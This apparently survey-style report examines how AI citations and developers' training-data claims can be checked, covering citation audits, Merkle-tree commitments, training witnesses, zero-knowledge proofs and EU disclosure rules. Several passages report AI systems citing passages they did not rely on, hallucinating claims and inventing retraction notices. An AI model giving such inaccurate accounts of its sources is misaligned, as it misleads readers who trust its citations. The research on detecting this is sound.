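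The AI company Oumi reported a result that looks much worse. According to The Decoder, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in AI Overviews when Google used Gemini 2, and 56% when it used Gemini 3. Oumi says it checked every sentence with its own language model, in late 2025 and again in early 2026.

The two studies use different units, which could account for much of the gap. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contain about 13 claims each. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of the overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The figures of 11% of claims and 56% of answers are therefore compatible, although the studies also used different searches. A quoted "citation accuracy" means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of claims, links or whole answers.

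Citations also fail checks for different reasons. The blog post *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (The AI Downside, 2026) describes how a firm, Haus Research, audited 1,826 citations from the AI search engine Perplexity. The audit found that 34.7% led to pages that either would not open or contained none of the cited figures. Rao and colleagues found that almost all pages that returned a "forbidden" error to their software opened in an ordinary browser, so a person may have been able to check some of the pages that failed the audit.

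The post also reports that three linked websites had published 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages, which became the third-largest source for Perplexity's product recommendations. A citation to such a page could be worthless even if checks confirm that the page exists and supports the claim.

### Where research agents lose their sources

In a deep research system, one agent may search, another take notes and a third write the report, so a statement passes through several hands before a reader sees it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the agent that introduced an error. For a given sentence, a language model acting as judge works through these steps:

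1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If together they do not fully support it, the agent hallucinated.
2. It discards the passages that came without a citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on unsourced material.
3. It checks the citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, or if they cover only part of the support, the agent lost a source.

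The researchers applied this to three leading open-source systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of the sampled sentences, while an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that took notes from many sources made mistakes in 71%. The AI-Q agent that writes the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the reader. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were faulty citations for claims that its input did support. Human annotators agreed with the judge's exact verdict on 76% of 50 sentences, so these figures are approximate.

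Many of the unsupported claims in such a report therefore had a source somewhere in the system. Hirsch and colleagues improved the share of properly supported claims by about 5% when they gave the writing agent the original excerpts instead of another agent's notes and told it to avoid unsourced material. Software could go further by attaching an identifier to each excerpt and copying the two together, so that the model never has to retype a source.

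### Whether the model used the source

A correct and well-supported citation can still point to a source the model did not use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by altering the sources. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a question and five passages, and had it cite one passage after each sentence of its answer. They then added four consecutive words from one of those sentences to a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

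In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Planting words in passages that the answer had not cited at all moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the added words the citation never moved, because the model's input was then identical to the original. Another version of the test shows why this comparison is necessary. When the words went into passages that the model had already cited for some other sentence, it cited those passages again 79% to 90% of the time, but without the added words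 it cited them every time.

Khan and Bhuyan call the moved citations unfaithful, but the test shows only that the model attaches some citations by matching words, not which passage produced the original answer. A citation that does not move may also be unfaithful, since the model might have known the answer already. Three search agents that other teams trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

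An auditor could use the system's retrieval log, or a manifest that lists retrieved papers, to check whether the phonetics group's paper was available to the model when it answered, but not whether the model relied on it.

### Retracted papers

A paper can exist, match its citation and support the statement, and still be unreliable because the journal has retracted it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. In 82%, 84% and 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted, even though the retractions came at least nine months before their training data ended. Thelwall chose the most widely discussed articles, so the models probably do worse on obscure ones.

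The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling an unretracted article retracted. Given the full text of 34,070 such articles, they did so 55 times, in about 0.1% of the usable answers. Some of these false claims included an invented retraction notice with a journal, a DOI-like string and reasons. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong.

A copy of a paper in a model's training corpus or search index may predate the paper's retraction notice, so the model is a poor source for checking whether a paper has been retracted. A DOI leads to the publisher's current page, where the notice should appear. Software that retrieves papers could follow the DOI when answering and warn the reader. This check works only for citations with a DOI and for publishers that clearly mark retracted articles.

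### Whether a DOI lets a reader recompute a quoted number

Readers can sometimes check a statistic that a model quotes against the counts in the cited paper, without following a DOI to the underlying dataset. Khan and Bhuyan's abstract gives the rate of unfaithful citations on Wikipedia questions as "roughly one citation in seven". The counts in the paper are 52 of 371, 29 of 319 and 64 of 433, which add up to 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The abstract by Rao and colleagues mentions 53,090 web addresses from ten systems on one test, but the paper's counts for those systems add up to 23,269. The larger number may include repeats or systems that the researchers later excluded. A model that repeated either abstract's figure would be citing the abstract accurately, even though the figure differs from the paper's counts.

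When a paper omits its counts, a DOI helps only if it leads to the right files. İlter had deposited the data and code for the first version under a DOI, but could not reproduce its average and maximum rates per paper from them. Part of the classification came from a software version that was not in the deposit. The second version's deposit contains the code, the saved responses from each database and the verdict on every reference. A reader can count the 13 fabrications among 9,012 references and get 0.14%. Recounting does not test the verdicts, but İlter archived notes with them that let a reader look into individual cases.

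Readers can only partly check the HALLMARK figures quoted above in this way. Kim and colleagues released the individual predictions of the language models in their main comparison, but only summary results for the DOI lookup, so a reader would have to rerun all the lookups to verify the 21.8%. Rerunning a commercial model may give a different result. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the valid entries in May 2026 and 15.4% when the researchers repeated the test in September, so readers need the saved outputs to recompute the May figure.

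Even a complete deposit stops helping if the university deletes recordings but keeps the same DOI. Suppose the group published 15 as the average of the four vowel lengths in the earlier example (12, 14, 14 and 20), and the university later deleted the recording with the longest vowel. A model that quotes 15 cites the paper correctly, but a reader who follows the DOI and repeats the calculation gets 13.3.

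A version DOI and file hashes would show the reader that the files had changed. To recompute the 15, the reader would also need the missing length, the code and any rules for excluding recordings. The group could publish the table of vowel lengths without names or audio, if the speakers agree.

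## Proving claims about training data

Anyone with the table of vowel lengths can check the phonetics group's average without trusting the group. Outsiders can't do the same for a developer's claim that all its fine-tuning data can be used commercially, because the data and the training logs usually stay inside the company. The developer has to supply evidence, and the amount needed depends on the claim.

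### Four claims and what would establish them

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained on D" | Evidence that ties D's files to the run that produced the model | Evidence that the run skipped some of D |
| "We did not train on W" | A complete list of everything that entered the run, and a search of it for W | One document from W |
| "Every item is licensed" | A complete list, and permission for each item from someone entitled to give it | One item without permission |
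| "We kept the benchmark out" | A complete list, and a search for the test questions in any wording | One leaked question |

A developer's claim that it trained a model on particular data can be false. For example, it might say it used a large set of safety examples when it used only half of them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this data subtraction. But the claim concerns a known set of files, so the developer can support it with evidence for each file.

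The other three claims concern everything in the training data, and no number of accurate entries can establish them if one entry is missing. To show that its list is complete, a developer would have to show that:

- every document that entered the run is on the list
- the run started from random parameters, or from a base model with a complete list of its own
- the released model came out of that run, and nobody trained it further afterwards

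Most developers who fine-tune somebody else's base model cannot meet the second condition, whatever they record about their own work.

A claim of exclusion also depends on what counts as W. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set an inherently fuzzy concept, which developers could report by dataset, document, paragraph or exact sequence of text. In the invented example, the developer might say that it did not train on the Harbour Speech Corpus. This is true if the corpus means the university's exact files, but false if it also includes copies of the recordings at other sampling rates.

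A list of training data cannot show whether each use was licensed. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a rights claim should name the party affected, the operation, the protected resource, the stage of the pipeline and the institutional context. Otherwise people mistake evidence that a work was in a dataset for evidence that nobody had permission to use it. The operation and context matter for the university's recordings because the licence allows a research group, but not a company, to fine-tune a model on them.

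Claims of exclusion are easiest to check by searching when W is a benchmark, because W is small and the searcher has a copy. The search can still be difficult because people discuss test questions on forums and reword them. A developer can also truthfully claim that it kept the benchmark out of the training data and still inflate its score, by saving many versions of a model and releasing whichever does best on the benchmark.

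### Committing to a list with a Merkle tree

A developer can make its list hard to change later by publishing a commitment, a hash that binds it to the data without revealing them. Hashing the whole corpus as one file would work, but to check a single document an auditor would then need all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, give the usual construction with SHA-256. For eight documents, d1 to d8, and with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, it works like this:

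1. Hash each document to get eight leaves, h1 to h8.
2. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair. The first result is h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and the others are h34, h56 and h78.
3. Do the same again to get h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78).
4. Hash those two together to get the root, R = H(h1234 ‖ h5678).

The developer publishes the root, R, which is 32 bytes long. If an auditor asks whether d3 was on the list, the developer hands over d3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes d3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals R, then d3 was on the list when the developer published R. To pass this test with a document that was not on the list, the developer would have to break SHA-256.

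Each doubling of the corpus adds one hash to the proof. For the 9.7 billion documents in the deduplicated Olmo 3 pool, a proof needs 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte. C2PA's collection data hash also commits to a dataset, but as a flat list of hashes.

When a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, Xu, Luo and colleagues' method pairs the last node with itself, so a list of three documents has the same root as a list of four that repeats the third. Repetition affects what a model learns, so the developer should publish the number of documents along with the root.

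If the developer sorts the leaves by hash, it can prove that a document is absent from the list by revealing two neighbouring leaves whose hashes fall on either side of the document's. The auditor also needs assurance that the whole list is sorted. The proof covers only exact copies, because adding even one space to a document changes its hash.

A root does not show that the developer trained only on the documents beneath it. The developer could commit to eight properly licensed documents and train on those eight and a ninth. Xu, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their records establish integrity but do not show that anyone carried out the training correctly. A root also does not guarantee that the entries are true. If each leaf includes a licence field and one contains the student's mistaken "CC BY 4.0", the tree will preserve the mistake.

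### Connecting the list to the training run

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify that a training run used the data listed for it, and these differ greatly in the resources they require. In the table, the figures for re-running segments come from Choi and colleagues, and those for zero-knowledge proofs come from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The witness figures come from *Training Witnesses*, a September 2026 paper whose method can also show that particular data was not used.

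| Method | Who has to trust what | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | The auditor trusts the signer's account | No practical limit, because the signer only hashes files | Hashing and signing |
| Trusted hardware | The auditor trusts the chip maker and the program on the chip | Depends on the hardware | Encryption and checks, which vary with the hardware |
| Re-running segments | The developer trusts the auditor with its data, code and model | 124 million parameters for simulated cheating, 1 billion for one of the tests | 1.3% of the training compute, before re-running anything |
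| Zero-knowledge proof | Both trust the cryptography | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 2 to 4 minutes of proving per training example, plus 3 to 9 minutes of commitments |
| Training witness | The auditor trusts a disguised program on the developer's machine | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

### Signed attestations

Software companies already sign statements about how they built their programs, and the same tools work for models. In-toto is a standard format for these statements, and Sigstore is a system for signing and checking them. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the two fit together. An in-toto statement lists files and their hashes, an envelope around it carries the signature, and an outer bundle adds what a checker needs, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

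*Attesting LLM Pipelines* suggests putting a developer's training records into such a statement and binding them to the hash of the finished model. The developer in the invented example could sign a statement with the hash of the fine-tuned model, the root of the merged speech collection and the hash of the training script. Nobody could later attach the statement to a different model, because the hash would not match. The paper also describes a gate that checks these statements before a company uses a model, then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. The team had not yet measured how much delay the gate causes.

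Signing is the only one of these methods in wide commercial use. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue using an Open Source Security Foundation specification that covers the hashes of all the files in a model's directory. Few people may check the signatures, though. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators who download a model still have to verify its signature by hand. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes another gap, between a signed model and the quantized copies, with less precise parameters, that people run. It cites a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, for attestations that would extend from the training data to a model's outputs.

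An attestation gives an auditor a fixed, dated statement to compare with other evidence, even if the signer's account is wrong. A developer who signs a false attestation can't later attribute the false claim to a vague press release.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, during attestation, the hardware measures the program as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A remote auditor can then check which program is running before relying on its output.

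To support claims about training data, the measured program would have to hash every batch it reads, reject any data not under the published root, and sign a report containing the root and the hash of the finished model. If training started from random parameters, this would meet all three conditions for a complete list. The measurement covers the software at launch, not the data, so an auditor would have to read the program to confirm that it cannot load text any other way.

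Speed has been the obstacle to proving claims about training data with trusted execution environments (TEEs). TEEs began on ordinary processors, and NVIDIA later extended them to the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI (*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, 2025). According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most widely available TEEs still run on ordinary processors, where training a large model from start to finish is often impractical. The paper's design keeps the model and the checking code inside the TEE, sends the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted GPU, and then recomputes a random sample of the results inside the TEE. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips protect the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs, so the work does not need to be split this way, but data must be encrypted whenever it moves.

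The auditor has to trust the manufacturer's key and the design of the chip. A company auditing a supplier may accept this, but it is harder to accept in a dispute between governments when one side's companies make the chips.

### Re-running parts of the training

Choi and colleagues introduced proof of training data. The developer saves checkpoints during training and gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, code, settings and all the checkpoints. Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor re-runs a few segments and compares the results with the saved checkpoints, allowing for small differences between chips.

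A developer could try to forge a transcript by starting from a convenient set of parameters or arranging the data to steer the model towards a chosen result. The protocol prevents this by deriving the run's random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ … ‖ H(dn) ‖ r)

The developer picks r, a short number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order in which the model sees the documents. Changing one character in one document gives a different seed and an unrelated order. A developer therefore cannot train on one dataset and later find a second one that fits the same checkpoints. The paper suggests computing the seed with a Merkle tree, so that the developer has to reveal only part of the data.

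The auditor also needs a way to choose which segments to re-run. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly memorises data it has just been trained on, so its predictions for a document improve most at the checkpoint immediately after the document's segment, and the improvement then fades. This pattern is missing if the developer has invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the listed data. The auditor can check for it using 1% of the documents, which accounts for the 1.3% compute overhead. In the main experiment, training was divided into 18 segments, so re-running one would add more than 5%.

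The team simulated cheating on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The tests detected transcripts stitched together from two runs and checkpoints made by averaging. Undeclared data was harder to find, because an auditor cannot test whether a model has memorised documents the auditor has never seen. When the researchers added undeclared text to one segment, the parameters changed unusually far during that segment, and re-running it confirmed the cheating. The researchers acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

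This method is much better at testing the claim "we trained on D" than the claim "we did not train on W". It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, the part of fine-tuning that rewards good solutions, because the data do not exist before the run and so cannot determine the seed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an auditor that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. Liao and colleagues applied this to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that leaves a large base model unchanged and trains small added matrices. In outline, the proof of one training step works as follows:

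1. The developer commits to the parameters, the training example and the intermediate results, and so cannot alter them afterwards.
2. Most of the step is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The proof tests the sums at random points, where a wrong answer would almost certainly show. Its numbers come from a set of about 2²⁵⁴ values, so the chance of a lucky false answer is negligible.
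3. Some operations, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, are not simple sums. For these, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.
4. The same methods cover the gradients and the update to the added matrices.

The team tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. The commitments took longer than the proofs, at 156 to 554 seconds. If the developer in the invented example fine-tuned once on the text of each of the 1,240 transcripts, one at a time, the proofs and commitments would take a single GPU 4 to 11.5 days.

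In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), one of whom also worked on the LoRA proofs, estimate that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as much computation as running it. At that rate, proving a one-month pretraining run would take more than 80 years on the same machines. The provers they measured also convert a model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values first. A developer who wants a proof must therefore either train with arithmetic that suits the prover or prove a slightly different computation from the one it ran.

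The proof is cryptographically strong, but it covers only the fine-tuning, so it would not show whether the university's transcripts were in the base model's pretraining data. A dishonest developer could also fine-tune in secret first and present the result as its base model. An auditor can rule that out by comparing the base model's hash with the published hash.

*ZKPROV* (2025) saves effort by proving that a model is tied to an authorised dataset without proving the rest of the training. This helps a hospital that wants to know its supplier used the approved records, but is less useful for finding unapproved records.

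In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proofs for the largest training runs. They argue that rules based on computing power now rest on self-reporting, because regulators have no technical means of verification. Their proposal is still a plan, which *Training Witnesses* describes as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

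### Training witnesses

*Training Witnesses* comes closest to a practical answer to the exclusion problem. In its scheme, the developer wraps its training code in a program that writes a signed log, in which every entry contains a hash of the one before. For every update to the model, the program records hashes of the batch of data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. The fingerprint at the end of one update must match the one at the start of the next, which rules out undeclared training in between.

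The program then replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random after it has recorded their results. If the developer added an undeclared document to a replayed update, the replay would give different parameters. If k updates are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

| False updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 459 | 99% |

In the experiments, detection rates closely followed the theory, and detection was nearly certain at the doses that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' statistical test missed most of the added data. But the university's complaint could concern a single batch of transcripts, and one false update would go undetected 99 times in 100. To improve those odds, the developer could replay more updates, which would take more computation. It could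 not keep repeating the run until it passed, because the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned one as a failure.

The log holds a hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, so someone with a copy of W can compute the same hashes and search for them. The project's public website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that suits claims of exclusion because it never misses a hash it contains, though it sometimes reports a match for one it doesn't. The search would still miss a paraphrase or translation of W.

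The paper supports queries about exclusion only if the verifier has both the model and its training data. With the model alone, the verifier can get assurance against undeclared data but cannot run the second kind of check. The verifier also needs the model's starting state, so the second condition for a complete list still applies to anyone who begins with a base model.

The weakest part is the assumption that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate the logging program. The program runs on a machine the developer controls, and its only protection is that it is heavily disguised. The paper also describes a version that replaces the disguise with a cryptographic proof, but the reported speeds are for the disguised program. The disguise is probably good enough for researchers who want credit on a shared leaderboard, which is the program's first use, but a large company facing a lawsuit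 would have the motive and the engineers to take the program apart.

The overhead figures come from runs of 100 million tokens on two GPUs, whereas the larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The two GPUs also spend much of their time exchanging data, which hides some of the extra work.

### Tests that outsiders can run

All these methods need the developer's cooperation. Without that or a court order, an outsider can use only what they learn from the model and any published data.

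If the developer has published its training corpus, testers can search it for benchmark questions. An index like the one behind OLMoTrace can find every question that appears word for word, and a similarity code can find some of the near copies. For a closed model, testers can compare its scores on the published questions with its scores on new ones. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 old questions right and 70% of 1,000 new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points, so the model may have trained on the old questions, or the new ones may be harder.

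In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer who wants a credible score commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test texts. A zero-knowledge proof then shows how well the committed model does on them. The developer can't have trained on texts that the auditor had not yet chosen, so the auditor doesn't need to know what was in the training data. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These times cover only some of the model's operations, on texts of 512 tokens. Proving the test result takes far less computation than proving the training because it leaves out the gradients and updates.

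Membership inference, which looks for unusually confident predictions, can support a claim that a document was in a model's training data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque et al., 2026) presents PRISM, a test for showing that a dataset was not used. PRISM ranks the dataset's tokens by the probability each of two models gives them, then measures how well the rankings match. The rankings tend to match more closely when neither model was trained on the dataset than when one was. In the paper's experiments, PRISM correctly ruled out membership for every dataset tried and produced no false positives.

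This would be the university's most direct way to test a denial, but the tester needs the probabilities of individual tokens, and the comparison is informative only if the other model did not see the data. The test also has to be run on whole datasets, because the effect of a single document is usually too small to measure.

### Planted texts

Data owners can get a better test by adding canaries before they publish their data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes canaries as unique pieces of text inserted into data so that they can be recognised in a model later. Benchmark publishers use a simple version, putting a fixed string on every page so that people compiling training data can filter those pages out. If a model can complete the string, at least one of those pages got into its training data.

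Secret markers can provide evidence that a model was trained on a corpus, with a measurable error rate. Suppose the university writes 1,000 invented sentences about the harbour, picks one at random and puts it in the corpus. Later it ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives each. If the model never saw the corpus, each sentence is equally likely to rank first, so the planted one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. Because the choice is random, similar texts in the training data cannot bias this test as they can other tests of inclusion.

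A marker seen only once in training may affect a model too little to detect, but results from several markers can be combined. If the university plants 20 markers, each with its own 999 alternatives, a model that never saw them should rank about one of the 20 in the top 5% of its group. The chance of five or more ranking that high by luck is about 1 in 400.

Repeating a marker also helps, as it did for the papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted. But cleaning that removes recurring passages, like the Olmo 3 team's, would delete an identical marker placed in every transcript. Markers therefore have to appear often enough to leave a trace, with enough variation that cleaning doesn't remove them.

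The university would also have to show that it chose the markers before it saw the model's answers. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes more generally that such tests are more persuasive when administrative records tie the result to a known resource and date. Depositing a hash of the marker list in an archive on the day the corpus comes out would be enough.

If every copy of the corpus contains the same markers, a positive result cannot show whether the developer used the original or the student's copy. The university could give each person who downloads the corpus a different set of markers to find out whose copy leaked, but every copy would then have different hashes, and nobody could check a file against a single published value.

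### What a DOI or card needs to serve as a leaf

A DOI alone makes a poor leaf in a Merkle tree, because hashing the DOI string commits the developer only to a name, and the files behind it can change. A dataset card is better, but only if it includes the hashes of the files.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, compute each leaf from the training example together with its source, its licence and a hash of the preprocessing. The design is more useful than the paper's speed figures, for which Xia and colleagues could find no stated base model. To support the claims in the first table, a leaf for the speech corpus would need at least these fields:

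| Field | What it must contain | What the student's card had |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The hash of the exact bytes used in training | Hashes of the files before the company converted them |
| Identifier | The DOI of one version, not of the whole series | Nothing |
| Licence | A standard code, a hash of the full terms and the date someone read them | CC BY 4.0, which was wrong |
| Authority | Who stated the licence, and where | The student's username |
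| Processing | The hash of the input files and of the code that changed them | Nothing, since the student changed nothing |

The authority field would be the most useful for exposing the error, because an auditor could see that the licence came from a student's account and not from the university. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted programs that fetch a web page and certify which site it came from. The developer could strengthen the evidence by including in the leaf a certified copy of the licence page that the DOI leads to. The survey points out that this proves where the information came from but not that it is correct, though for a licence the rights holder's own page is usually the best evidence.

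Field order and spacing need fixed rules, because two cards with the same content but different layouts have different hashes. Hashing the text and the metadata separately and then combining the hashes lets the developer reveal a licence without revealing the document.

Suppose a university publishes 1,240 recordings under one DOI, and a company trains a model on them. The DOI covers the whole collection, but a training run reads the recordings one by one. The university could build a Merkle tree over the recordings and publish its root in the DOI's metadata. If the company used the original files, it could insert that root into its own larger tree as a single branch, and anyone could check that the same 32 bytes appear in both places. Converting the recordings to a lower sampling rate would break this link, because the converted files would have different hashes. The company would then have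 to record the roots for both the original and converted files and keep the conversion code, so that an auditor could repeat the conversion.

Protecting privacy makes outside checking harder. With plain hashes, anyone who holds a recording can look for it among a developer's published leaves without asking permission, including people who want to know whether a particular villager took part. Adding a secret random number to each leaf prevents this, but the university then needs the developer's help to search for its own files. If two speakers withdraw their consent, the developer can delete their recordings and the random numbers for those recordings, but keep the leaves. Proofs for the other recordings will still work, and nobody, including the auditor, can tell what the two leaves stood for.

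## Disclosure required by law and courts

The EU and California require developers to publish only a short description of their training data, and no law requires them to publish a Merkle root or a training log. Anyone who wants more has to ask the developer, persuade a regulator to ask, or go to court.

### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including open models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained them on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must complete.

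| Part of the form | What the developer must enter | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its versioned name, and the name of any model it modifies | Names, with a link to the older model's summary |
| Size of the data | One of three ranges each for text, images, audio and video | None |
| Public datasets | An entry for each large one, and a general description of the rest | "Identifier/name" and a link |
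| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | None |
| Other private data | The main datasets if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description | "Identifiers/names" |
| Web pages the developer crawled | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the domains that supplied the most content | Domain names, such as example.com |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | None |
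| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Model names, with links to their summaries |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | None |

A developer can therefore enter a DOI or SWHID for a public dataset, but a plain name is enough. The form has no field for a dataset's version, hash or licence. The developer in the invented example could complete it correctly while wrongly believing that it may use all its data commercially.

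The size ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the Olmo 3 mix, at 5.93 trillion, falls in the same range as corpora thousands of times smaller. A public dataset counts as "large" only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify. For crawled pages, developers list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The scope of the 10% rule is unclear, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

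The domain list covers only pages crawled by or for the developer. A developer who takes the same pages from Common Crawl names Common Crawl instead of listing the domains. The form also covers only training data, so it can't be used to check citations to documents that the software retrieved while answering.

The Harbour Speech Corpus would almost certainly not appear. It holds 38 hours of audio, which is below the 3% threshold if a developer uses more than about 1,270 hours of public recordings. Even above the threshold, it would not be listed separately from the company's merged collection, because the Commission treats a pre-packaged collection as one dataset.

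The Commission says it weighed rights holders' interests against trade secrets, and that the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed. The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the deals, although an author whose publisher signed a deal may not know about it. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission adopted the group's proposed categories but replaced the proposed exact figures with broad ranges.

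For domains missing from the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office will not check whether the developer used a particular work. To find that out, a rights holder has to rely on mediation or a national court.

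### The March 2026 quality assessment

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the form into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. Each answer scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions carry more weight. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension.

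A search in January 2026 found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller organisations, and a similar document that Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model but did not label as the required summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
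| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". SpeakLeash lost points because it sent readers to research papers instead of listing its datasets. An auditor might prefer the papers, but non-researchers would find the answer harder to use.

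The scores measure how well each developer filled in the form, not whether its answers were true, because the researchers could not see the training data. A developer with little to declare also does well. Bria trained only on licensed data, which the form barely covers, and scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but the published section scores for Apertus average 95.2% for transparency, not 92.9%. None of this affects the gap between Phi-4 and the rest.

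### What the large developers have published

The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers must publish the summary by the day a model goes on sale in the EU. Developers of older models have until August 2027. In March 2026 the leading companies had published no summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, from Tech Policy Press. Many published them shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July.

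The researchers' online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency* from the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries at the start of December, including 64 with grades. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral had each published at least one, as had the Chinese developers DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. None of these eleven companies received higher than a C+ on either measure. Small developers, such as Pleias in France, received the best grades.

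The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none, 14 of them from Google. Some of these cases are arguable, because one summary may cover several models if their individual summaries would be identical. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders cannot tell whether the two models share their training data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on time, the day before the model did. Its entries are a good example of what a C+ for transparency means in practice:

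- Under large public datasets, OpenAI names Common Crawl without a version or a link.
- Under domain names, it lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources", and no domains.
- Asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements, yes or no, it added a third box marked "Other" and ticked that.
- It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, without links to their summaries.
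- Its measures against illegal content "may include" filtering and hash-matching.

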